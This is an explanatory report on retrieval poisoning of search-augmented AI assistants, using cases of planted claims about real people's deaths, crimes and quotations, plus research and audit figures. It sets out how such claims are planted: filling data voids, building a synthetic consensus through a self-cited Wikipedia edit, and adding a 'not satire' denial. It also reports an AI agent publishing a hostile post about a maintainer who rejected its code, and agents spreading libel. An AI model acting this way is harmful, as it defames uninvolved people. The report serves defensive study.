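# How AI assistants should answer questions about real people when search results have been poisoned

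## How does an AI assistant answer a question about a person, and what does it mean for the record to be poisoned?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. On its own, a model can draw only on the text it learned from, so most assistants also search the web. A language model that searches the web or another document collection and writes its answer from what it finds is called a search-augmented model. Searching keeps answers current, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page some chance of influencing them. In June 2026, for example, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature presented Donald Trump as dead of rabies, with two websites as its sources, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database.

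False claims about real people are mainly of three kinds: that someone has died, committed a crime, or said something they never said. A false claim of death is the simplest to follow because whether someone has died is a yes-or-no question. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that Google searches for "is Trump dead" rose on August 29, 2025, the day a post on X announced his death without evidence. The post drew 13.8 million views.

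### From the question to the answer

When a user asks an assistant "Is [name] dead?", the model may first have to decide whether to search. OpenAI leaves that choice to the model in its main interface for developers. If the model doesn't search, it answers from memory alone. Models usually search when asked about current facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on recently changed facts, including some deaths. With search available, the model searched in all 1,747 test runs.

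An AI assistant usually rewords the user's question before searching. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to ChatGPT's website twenty times each under two model settings, ran smaller sets under two others, and recorded the search queries. Under GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no recorded query matched the user's question word for word. GPT-5.5 Instant sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting, sent almost 12 over about three rounds, and more than half of its later queries targeted a particular website. On simple factual lookups, however, only 11% of its runs went past the first round. For a simple question such as "Is [name] dead?", one query may well determine what the model reads, and a query such as "[name] death 2026" would favour pages that discuss the person's death over other pages about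 their life.

The search tool then returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). Luna received 23 results per search on average. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. ChatGPT's ranking correlated more with closeness in meaning than with shared keywords, though neither correlation was strong. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries. Someone who hears that ChatGPT has declared them dead and asks it the same question to check may therefore get different pages and a different answer.

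Opening a page is a separate action from searching. Luna opened at least one page in 46.4% of its runs and otherwise worked from the snippets. The snippets therefore matter a good deal, and they often contradict each other about whether someone has died. Walters and colleagues examined a fixed list of search results for each of 43 people who had died after the models' training ended. At least one snippet mentioned the death for 39 of them, and at least one described the person in the present tense, as if still living, for 23. At least 19 people therefore had both kinds of snippet in the same list, even though the study involved no planted pages.

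Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which cover only part of what it retrieved. GPT-5.5 Instant had about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited six or seven pages. OpenAI gives developers a separate list of everything the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Other products use fewer sources, such as DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which links each answer to one or two. One reason, according to the company's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews*, is that language models can get confused by a lot of overlapping information. A reader can easily check two links, but if one of the two pages is false, so is half of the visible evidence.

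### What the model remembers and what it retrieves

An AI assistant that searches the web draws on both its training text and the search results when it answers. The model can no longer consult the training text, but it can partly reproduce its content. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and a model may know nothing of later events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff for each of the company's Claude models.

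A model's knowledge becomes thinner before its training data ends, probably because people go on writing about any given month for years, so the model sees relatively little about the last few. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* therefore separates the end of the training data from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but its reliable cutoff is February 2025. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If a user asks one of them in December 2026 about someone who died in October, the model's memory will include that person only as alive.

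Search closes most of this gap. On claims about facts that had changed after the cutoff, Luna was right 55.7% of the time from memory, little better than chance, and 97.5% of the time with search (both figures exclude cases in which it declined to answer). Trusting memory over the web is therefore a poor defence against false pages. Memory can help a model reject a claim that someone died in 2019 if the training text includes interviews with them from 2024. It can't help the model judge a claim that someone died last week, because every real death after the cutoff also conflicts with what the model learned.

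### Retrieval poisoning and five other failures

Retrieval poisoning means publishing false material so that a search-augmented model finds and repeats it, without altering the model. A planted claim is a false statement published for this purpose. Computer scientists mostly study the attack on closed document collections. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes it as injecting poisoned documents into a system's database so that the model generates the text the attacker wants. On the open web, the attacker can achieve the same result without database access by publishing a page that the search tool retrieves.

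Several other failures produce the same false sentence, "[name] has died", and they need different fixes. The quickest way to tell many of them apart is to open the pages the answer is based on.

Sometimes no page contains the claim because the model invented it, a failure researchers call hallucination. There is then nothing on the web to correct or take down.

In other cases the page is accurate but concerns a different person with the same name. A genuine obituary of one John Smith becomes a false report if an assistant applies it to another. Careful researchers also have trouble with names. Walters and colleagues had to drop two people from their test set because they could not tie either name to a single individual.

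A page can also be about the right person but out of date. On August 8, 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim with a link to an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had held the job since March 1. An outdated page can also describe a dead person as living, though it cannot report a death before it happens. The problem is worse for crimes, because a news story about an arrest stays online after the acquittal, and an assistant that relies on it repeats an accusation that a court has rejected.

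Hiding instructions in a page is a different attack, which security researchers call prompt injection. The page contains text addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore other sources and report the person dead. *RADAR*, by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, lists prompt injection and the poisoning of a document collection as two separate ways to corrupt what a model retrieves. A planted claim can read like an ordinary news item and contain no command, so a filter that looks for commands will let it through. An attacker can also put a planted claim and hidden instructions on the same page.

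Poisoning of training data changes the model's memory instead of its search results. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Afterward, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. A falsehood learned this way can appear in answers even when search is switched off, and deleting the original posts does not remove it from the model. A page planted to influence today's searches may also end up in the training data for next year's models.

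The definition of poisoning depends on intent, which is hard to infer from a page. A satirical obituary falls outside the definition but can have exactly the same effect. The distinction matters to investigators and courts, but when the model answers, it has only the page's text and whatever else it can find.

### Data voids

The effect of a planted claim depends on what else exists under the same query. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term on which relevant material is limited, missing or deeply problematic. Michael Golebiewski, who coined the term, and danah boyd both worked at Microsoft, he on its search engine Bing. One of their examples was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, directory and land-price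 services generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the place. *Data Voids* judges that someone could get a new website onto that first page relatively easily. Later pages matter little, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

Many private people are probably in much the same position as that town. A search may return a staff page, an old race result and a few directory entries. None of these states that the person is alive, because people rarely publish that about anyone. A planted obituary is then the only result that addresses the user's question, and a search tool that ranks by meaning is likely to place it high. Well-known people have more protection because thousands of dated pages show them at work, and fact-checkers soon look into a rumour of their death. The rabies answer shows that this protection can fail.

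This step from towns to people is an inference. Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, argued from individual cases and did not measure how exposed any group of people was. Still, the first type of void in their 2018 list involves the names of places and suspects just after a violent attack. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had associated the town and the gunman's name with "Antifa", the militant anti-fascist movement, and pushed that association onto the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search engines cut the headline short and showed the accusation without the attribution.

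A name can therefore become a data void for a few hours. In the expanded version of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd noted that legitimate news eventually fills such a gap, but that manipulators use the time before it does. For a private person who never makes the news, nothing may ever fill it. Deleting the false page may not be enough either, because the original 2018 paper warned that new malicious content easily surfaces where nothing good has replaced the old. The target of a planted claim may therefore have to publish material about themselves.

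Part of the weakness came from the design of search engines. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that search engines at the time always tried to return something and never indicated to users that there was too little information. Because a search-augmented model writes sentences, it can instead abstain, which means declining to state an answer because the evidence does not settle it.

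### Two opposite errors

An assistant can be wrong about a person in two ways. It can repeat a falsehood by reporting that a living person has died, accusing someone of a crime that never happened, or quoting words nobody said. It can also deny a truth by treating a real death as a hoax, a real conviction as a smear, or a genuine quotation as a fake.

A model may deny a true fact about a person even when no one has poisoned the record. Simon Willison, a programmer, reads the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, which are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. He found that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, without that sentence the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won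 the 2020 election. But Anthropic lists the training data for both 4.6 models as running to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The model seems to have rejected a true claim because it resembled an earlier false one. Anthropic dropped the sentence from the prompt for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

Efforts to stop an assistant from repeating planted claims can easily make it reject true ones. In the first hour, a true report of an unexpected death looks much like a planted one. Either may appear on only a few new pages, perhaps from sites without strong reputations, while older pages describe the person as living. The death of a little-known person may only ever be reported in one notice on a funeral home's website. A rule that rejects every report of a death with only one source would stop some planted claims, but it would also reject these true reports. A test containing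 only planted death claims can mislead because an assistant that answers "alive" about everyone would get a perfect score. Walters and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by pairing each outdated claim with a true claim about the same fact.

Abstaining avoids both errors, but it fails a user who asks about a relative whose death notice is real. How acceptable that is depends on the claim. With an alleged crime, repeating a falsehood usually does more damage than giving no answer, because it harms a named person who took no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. With a death, the balance is less clear and depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer.

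## Which cases of planted claims about people have been documented?

Only a few planted claims about people have been traced from first publication to correction. Most were jokes or experiments whose creators later explained what they had done, whereas someone who plants a false accusation has good reason to keep quiet. The documented cases therefore show what is possible, but they probably make the practice look more harmless than it is, and they are little help in estimating how common it is.

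### Deaths

The false claim that Donald Trump died of rabies began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post false statements in the hope that AI models will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the forum started in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers. Most of its posts are silly, such as one announcing that American regulators had ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. A favourite theme was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Members posted mourning messages and forged screenshots and discussed the death in the comments as if it were real, according to Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab.

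The story then spread to WKNA49, a website that presented itself as a local broadcaster in West Virginia. According to Tom's Guide, the site reported on June 7 that Trump had died too, after Vance bit him. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appeared to run largely on AI and that took its story from r/poisonai. If so, the forum's members may not have needed to build a news site, because an automated one picked up their joke. Tom's Guide called WKNA49 an "official news channel", so the site seems to have fooled at least one journalist as well.

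The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) identifies the two sources behind the answer from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist as the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump, so the whole claim came from the false WKNA49 page. The ABC link added only a well-known name. A reader who glanced at the citations would have seen two apparent news organisations and no sign of the joke forum.

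The published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes that he died. The screenshot is good evidence that Search Assist accepted a planted claim, but it doesn't show how Search Assist would have answered a neutral question such as "Is Trump alive?"

Like Search Assist, the AI search feature of Brave, a browser and search engine company, repeated the claim that Vance had died. Antipov reports that a Brave representative responded that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. Which assistants did not repeat the claim is harder to tell. Some r/poisonai members complained that AI models kept answering that Vance was alive and described his death as satire. Those complaints were part of the joke, so they are only weak evidence, but they suggest that some models answered correctly.

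It is also unclear which model wrote DuckDuckGo's answer. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, lists five models from other companies behind DuckDuckGo's AI products, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but doesn't identify the one responsible. Dellinger attributes the error partly to the coordinated campaign and partly to a model drawing false connections between sources, an explanation consistent with the stray ABC citation.

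The false answer probably lasted less than three weeks. It can't have cited the WKNA49 story before June 7, the press reported the answer on June 25, and by June 27 DuckDuckGo had said it was fixed. The company said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and that it planned further updates. Correcting the answer did not change the underlying pages, so another assistant could still find them.

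People who publish fake obituaries of ordinary people usually do it for advertising money. When searches for a name rise after an accident or a death, some website operators quickly post obituaries to attract visitors. In February 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge described a case in which a woman died in December 2023 and several sites announced that a former journalist close to her had died too. Friends grieved for him before learning that he was alive. Sato's report was about Google's search results, not chatbots, and Google has since tightened its spam policy.

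Obituary spam is a borderline case of a planted claim, because the operators want people to find the page but may not care whether the person is dead. These pages appear just when people start searching for the person's name, and several sites may make the same mistake before the family has published anything.

### Honours that nobody won

People can openly plant a claim to an invented honour and study the results because the claim harms almost no one. Two such experiments are known in some detail, and in both, people made the claims about themselves.

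Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, planted a false claim that he was the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a 1994 card game that to his knowledge has no world championship. He set up a website with an AI-written press release announcing that he had won the title in January 2025 in Munich, where he has never been. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only the website. By his account, the work took about twenty minutes and the web address cost about $12.

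Stoner asked several leading assistants who the champion was, and they named him. He doesn't report any exceptions. He had picked the question because he expected the whole internet to hold perhaps ten meaningful sources on it, none of which would contradict him. This made it a data void, as described in the previous section. The experiment shows that assistants will use whatever they find in a data void, but not that they would repeat his claim if they also found good evidence against it.

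His two pages were enough to create what is called a synthetic consensus, in which pages from one actor look like separate sources supporting the same claim. The Wikipedia paragraph seemed to confirm the press release but had no other basis. If WKNA49 simply rewrote posts from r/poisonai, it had a similar effect, though nobody need have coordinated the two.

The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until Stoner published his account in 2026, although any reader could have corrected it. It was removed within minutes of publication, but that is weak evidence of how well Wikipedia catches such edits, because his account had just revealed this one. Stoner points out that a model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from those months may have learned the claim about his championship.

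In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, planted a false claim about himself using a single page on his personal website. The page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The other names were invented reporters and real colleagues who had given permission. According to Germain's account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking in less than 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

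Despite the title of Schneier's post, the speed shows that this was almost certainly retrieval poisoning and not poisoning of training data.

Claude's resistance is encouraging but hard to interpret. Claude may have read the page and judged it to be a joke, or its search may never have returned the page. Only the first would show good judgement, and we can't tell which happened from the answer alone. Resistance can also vary within a brand, because a company's models differ and so do the search results they receive.

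Germain noticed that the assistants' answers sometimes included a caveat that the ranking might be a joke. He then added a line to the page stating that it was not satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to give the claim more weight. This is an informal observation without a control group, but if it holds, someone who publishes a false page can make assistants less likely to question it by adding a denial to the page.

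The correction seems to have come mostly from publicity. Germain's stunt was widely covered, including in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On February 25, a commenter on Schneier's blog asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, about the hot dog eating title. Grok still began by calling Germain the "self-proclaimed" reigning champion, but then explained that he had made up the contest to test chatbots. One answer in a comment thread is weak evidence, but it suggests that the coverage had supplied the missing information about the contest.

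### Crimes

The best-documented campaign of false accusations against private people predates search-augmented chatbots. *A Vast Web of Vengeance*, Kashmir Hill's January 2021 article in the New York Times, describes a woman in Canada who spent years posting fabricated accusations, some of serious crimes, about people she held grudges against and their relatives and colleagues. She targeted more than a hundred people. One family traced the accusations against them to a job she had lost in the early 1990s.

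Much of the material appeared on complaint sites, which let anonymous users accuse named people of fraud, infidelity or worse. If a target had little else online, the posts could dominate search results for their name. The posts were hard to remove because some complaint sites have a policy of refusing to take them down. In the same month as Hill's article, an Ontario judge ruled against the woman and gave the plaintiffs ownership of the posts so that they could ask websites to delete them. Google later changed how it ranks such sites.

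Later that year, Hill and her colleague Aaron Krolik looked at how the accusations multiplied. Krolik posted insults about himself on a handful of these sites, and other complaint sites soon copied them. The site owners wanted more pages and were not part of any campaign against him. Some of the same industry also earned money from people who paid to have posts removed. One false accusation can therefore spread to many pages without further effort from its author.

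Hill's account doesn't involve a chatbot, so it can't show how an assistant would handle those posts. It does show that there are many of them and that, unlike the hot-dog title, nobody wrote them as a test. A model that treated each complaint site as an independent source would find many that seem to corroborate accusations against an innocent person.

Accusations against politicians often come from better-funded operations. In September 2024, a website for a nonexistent San Francisco television station falsely reported that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, had injured a girl in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Microsoft's threat analysts attributed the story to a Russian group they call Storm-1516, which had hired an actor to play the victim in a video. Reporters found that a photograph supposedly showing the damaged car came from a 2018 crash in Guam.

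This resembles the WKNA49 episode. In both cases a website imitated local news, which people tend to trust and few readers outside the area can check. There are also so many local outlets that an unfamiliar name raises little suspicion. But the Harris story had a different purpose, which was to persuade voters, whether or not any AI system ever read it.

Systematic tests reveal more than single cases about how assistants treat this kind of material, and the results vary. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they did "surprisingly well", a phrase from its full headline. The test also shows why exposure differs between search engines. Google displayed an AI summary for all but three of the queries, while Microsoft's Bing did so for fewer than half. When a search engine shows no AI summary, the smear can't appear there, although the user may still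 find the original page in the links.

### Statements

The rabies episode included statements falsely attributed to officials as well as false reports of deaths. On r/poisonai, someone shared a forged post in which Trump appeared to mourn Vance on Truth Social, Trump's social network. The WKNA49 article falsely claimed that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had advised Trump that a bite from Vance would give him something like superpowers. According to the AI Incident Database, Search Assist repeated fabricated details about Kennedy along with the two false death reports.

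A correction that dealt only with the claimed deaths would have missed the private remark attributed to Kennedy. Anyone can see that Trump and Vance are alive, but readers can't verify what Kennedy said in private by checking that he is alive and in office. The article cited unnamed sources for the remark, as genuine political reporting often does.

Stoner's press release also contained a planted quotation, in which he called his opponents the toughest he had ever faced. He wrote it in about thirty seconds. Invented quotations take little effort to write, and they make a page look more like ordinary journalism.

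Two other false or hostile accounts, both about Scott Shambaugh, appeared in February 2026, and neither began as an attempt to poison search results. Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages and publishing pages, submitted code to the project. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then published a blog post that attacked his character and speculated about his motives.

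The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. An AI tool had produced them. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

The false quotations were hallucinated and then published, so they don't count as planted claims. But once they were on an established publication's website, a search-augmented model could have retrieved them from a more credible source than WKNA49. The prompt retraction limited that risk. Shambaugh worried more about the blog post, since a future employer might ask an assistant about him and the assistant might find it. It is not known whether any assistant repeated either text to someone who asked about him.

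### Agents as publishers

The Shambaugh case shows that a page attacking a real person no longer needs a human author. Agents can also pass a claim to one another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus and on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each had an email account, a lasting memory and access to Discord, a group chat service. The study's eleventh main case is about libel in the agents' community, and the introduction lists agents sharing libellous material with one another among the behaviours observed.

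The study was designed to find failures, and one successful attempt is enough to show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Humans also prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom used the features that would have let them work unattended. An agent that spreads libel may therefore often be carrying out a person's request, though not necessarily its owner's. In other cases in the study, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them.

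In a larger experiment, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how false claims spread when agents both read and write. They built a small simulated web of genuine background pages, then wrote 540 false claims, each placing an invented thing in a category, such as a product in a product line. Stoner's claim has the same form, since it placed him among world champions.

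The standard group had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five had to judge it for themselves. The fabricator began by publishing an article. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent

- searched the simulated web and saw the top three results,
- read messages from the agents it was connected to,
- accepted the claim, rejected it or declared itself uncertain,
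- updated its private memory.

Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round. The main measure was the share of the five ordinary agents that accepted the claim at the end.

Asked about the claims with no search results or messages, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance was far higher for every model, but the differences between models were large:

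| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The right-hand figures are averages over three ways of connecting the agents. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, acceptance rose from 85.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 94.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and still accepted 82.4% of those that Yu and colleagues had classed as impossible.

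Yu and colleagues also tested whether agents keep accepting false claims after the fabricator is removed. They had in mind a Chinese case from 2026, in which paid services filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that did not exist and several AI assistants later recommended it. In the simulation, they removed the fabricator after round 5 but left its articles online and the other agents' memories intact. By round 10, acceptance of the claims had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points. This part used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so stronger models may recover better.

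When Yu and colleagues stopped the ordinary agents from publishing anything, acceptance of the claim stayed high. The fabricator's original articles and the agents' memories of earlier rounds were apparently enough, so the evidence that republishing sustained the claim is weak. For a real person, this means that a planted page can keep harming them long after its author has lost interest, even if nobody copies it.

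None of the claims were about a real person, and the simulated web contained nothing about the invented things until the fabricator wrote about them. This resembles the situation of a private individual about whom little has been published online, so the results don't measure how likely an assistant is to believe a rumour about a famous person.

Corrections worked better than warnings. Without any defence, 84.4% of the ordinary agents accepted the claim. An instruction to think independently and weigh the evidence lowered this only to 79.7%, and labelling the genuine background pages as official made almost no difference, perhaps because those pages didn't mention the claim. Adding articles that refuted the claim after the fabricator had left lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. A victim can publish a refutation on the open web,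 but cannot send one to every assistant that may have read the false page.

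## How often do deployed assistants repeat planted claims?

When asked about a false news story, popular chatbots fail to refute it about a quarter of the time. This is the newest public figure, from a test NPR ran in mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false claims. Every question concerned a story already known to be false, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

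### How the audits work

NewsGuard has audited chatbots regularly since July 2024. In each round, its analysts pick ten false claims that are spreading online and give each chatbot three prompts per claim. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes these as a neutral prompt about the claim, a leading prompt that assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Ten chatbots therefore produce 300 answers, which NewsGuard sorts into those that repeat the claim, those that debunk it, and non-responses.

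A third of the prompts are thus unlike anything ordinary users would type, so the headline rate probably overstates the risk to them. NPR and NewsGuard left out malicious prompts in a July 2026 test. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed the premise accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. Many readers would have stopped before then, so NPR's strict rule seems right. According to the Business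 & Human Rights Resource Centre, NewsGuard's June 2024 audit had a separate category for answers that repeated a claim with a caution. The regular monitor reports no such category, so readers can't tell from its rates how many false answers came with a warning.

NPR also found that chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but that the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most. A Google spokesperson objected that the queries were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

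A false assumption in the question can cause errors even if nobody has planted anything on the web. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested four leading models on multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories. The models answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

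### The trend since 2024

In the best-known result, from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. In January 2026 the rate was "more than 28%", according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The May 2026 edition again covered 11 chatbots and ten claims, but its public summary gives no rate, so the January figure is the latest public one in the series. It isn't directly comparable with the newer NPR result, which came from different prompts and scoring.

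Other editions make the trend much less clear. NewsGuard's rate was 30% in the first edition, July 2024 (NewsGuard, 2024), 18% again in the September 2024 edition, and about 25% in the October 2024 edition. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports 94 false answers out of 330 for June 2025. A month later the rate was down to 20% (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). The last column of this table gives the false share of answers, excluding non-responses.

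| Edition | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked | False share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From August to August the rate of false answers nearly doubled, but from July to July it fell by a third. With only ten claims per round, a single claim that fools every chatbot on every prompt adds ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard suggested that July 2025 looked better because there was less fast-moving news. These numbers aren't enough to conclude that chatbots became worse at recognising falsehoods.

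The evidence for a decline in accuracy is therefore weak, but the fall in non-responses is clear. Axios reports that most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics in 2024. They later gained web search and began to answer. Between the two Augusts, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14.

Some of the rise in errors would have happened even if accuracy had stayed the same. In August 2024, 26% of the answers that took a position were false. If the chatbots had answered every question with that accuracy, they would have repeated 26% of the claims instead of 18%, a difference that accounts for about half of the increase. This assumes that the questions they declined were no harder than the rest.

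Whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful false answers are compared with non-responses. NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate", which counted both non-responses and false answers as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Yet NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average fail rate had doubled, apparently because it now counted only false answers. The 2024 refusals were not a good model of abstention, because they depended largely on the topic and not on the evidence.

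Products also differ widely from the average. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%, according to The Decoder, while Axios reported 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection. Each score is based on about 30 answers, so Claude's 10% amounts to three. Results also vary by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested seven languages in *AI Misinformation Monitor* and found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

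Every test in NewsGuard's series uses only false claims, so the results don't measure how often chatbots deny true ones. NewsGuard also sells data and services to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need them, though that doesn't make its results wrong. NPR also found a substantial failure rate when it did its own scoring, but it relied on NewsGuard's choice of claims and fact-checks.

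### Claims about named people

None of these audits gives a separate rate for claims about people, so only individual examples are available. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the Harris hit-and-run story, had fabricated the quotation. Six of the ten repeated it, according to The Decoder.

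Talbot and Olson found that a similar share of chatbots, six of 11, accepted a false story that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown to Iran. However, NewsGuard singled out both cases as notable failures, so they can't show whether chatbots generally accept false claims about people more or less often than other false claims.

Assistants seem to reject older claims about famous people more easily. In a small retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claim that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and both linked to fact-checkers.

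From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested newer claims by putting neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing each fact-check and again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact doesn't state how many answers were correct, so the error rate is unknown. Most errors concerned images or videos, and only about six concerned what a named person had done or said.

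In one of those cases, Grok first asserted a falsehood and later denied a fact. It correctly answered that Keir Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the country had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. In another case, a Gemini model rejected a false story about Prince William, then invented interventions by King Charles in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Both models' first answers would have passed an audit that checked only how they handled the original claim.

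OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the consumer products. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. The point about old models is fair, but Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered at first.

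All these claims were prominent enough to attract a professional fact-checker. The results therefore reveal little about false claims concerning private people.

### Deliberate flooding or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Much of the dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. By early 2025 the network had about 150 domains and targeted 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's audit in the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

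Few people read these sites. The Decoder cited fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were aimed at AI models and warned of "LLM grooming", a term Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) use for mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate what language models write. The term covers both retrieval poisoning and training-data poisoning.

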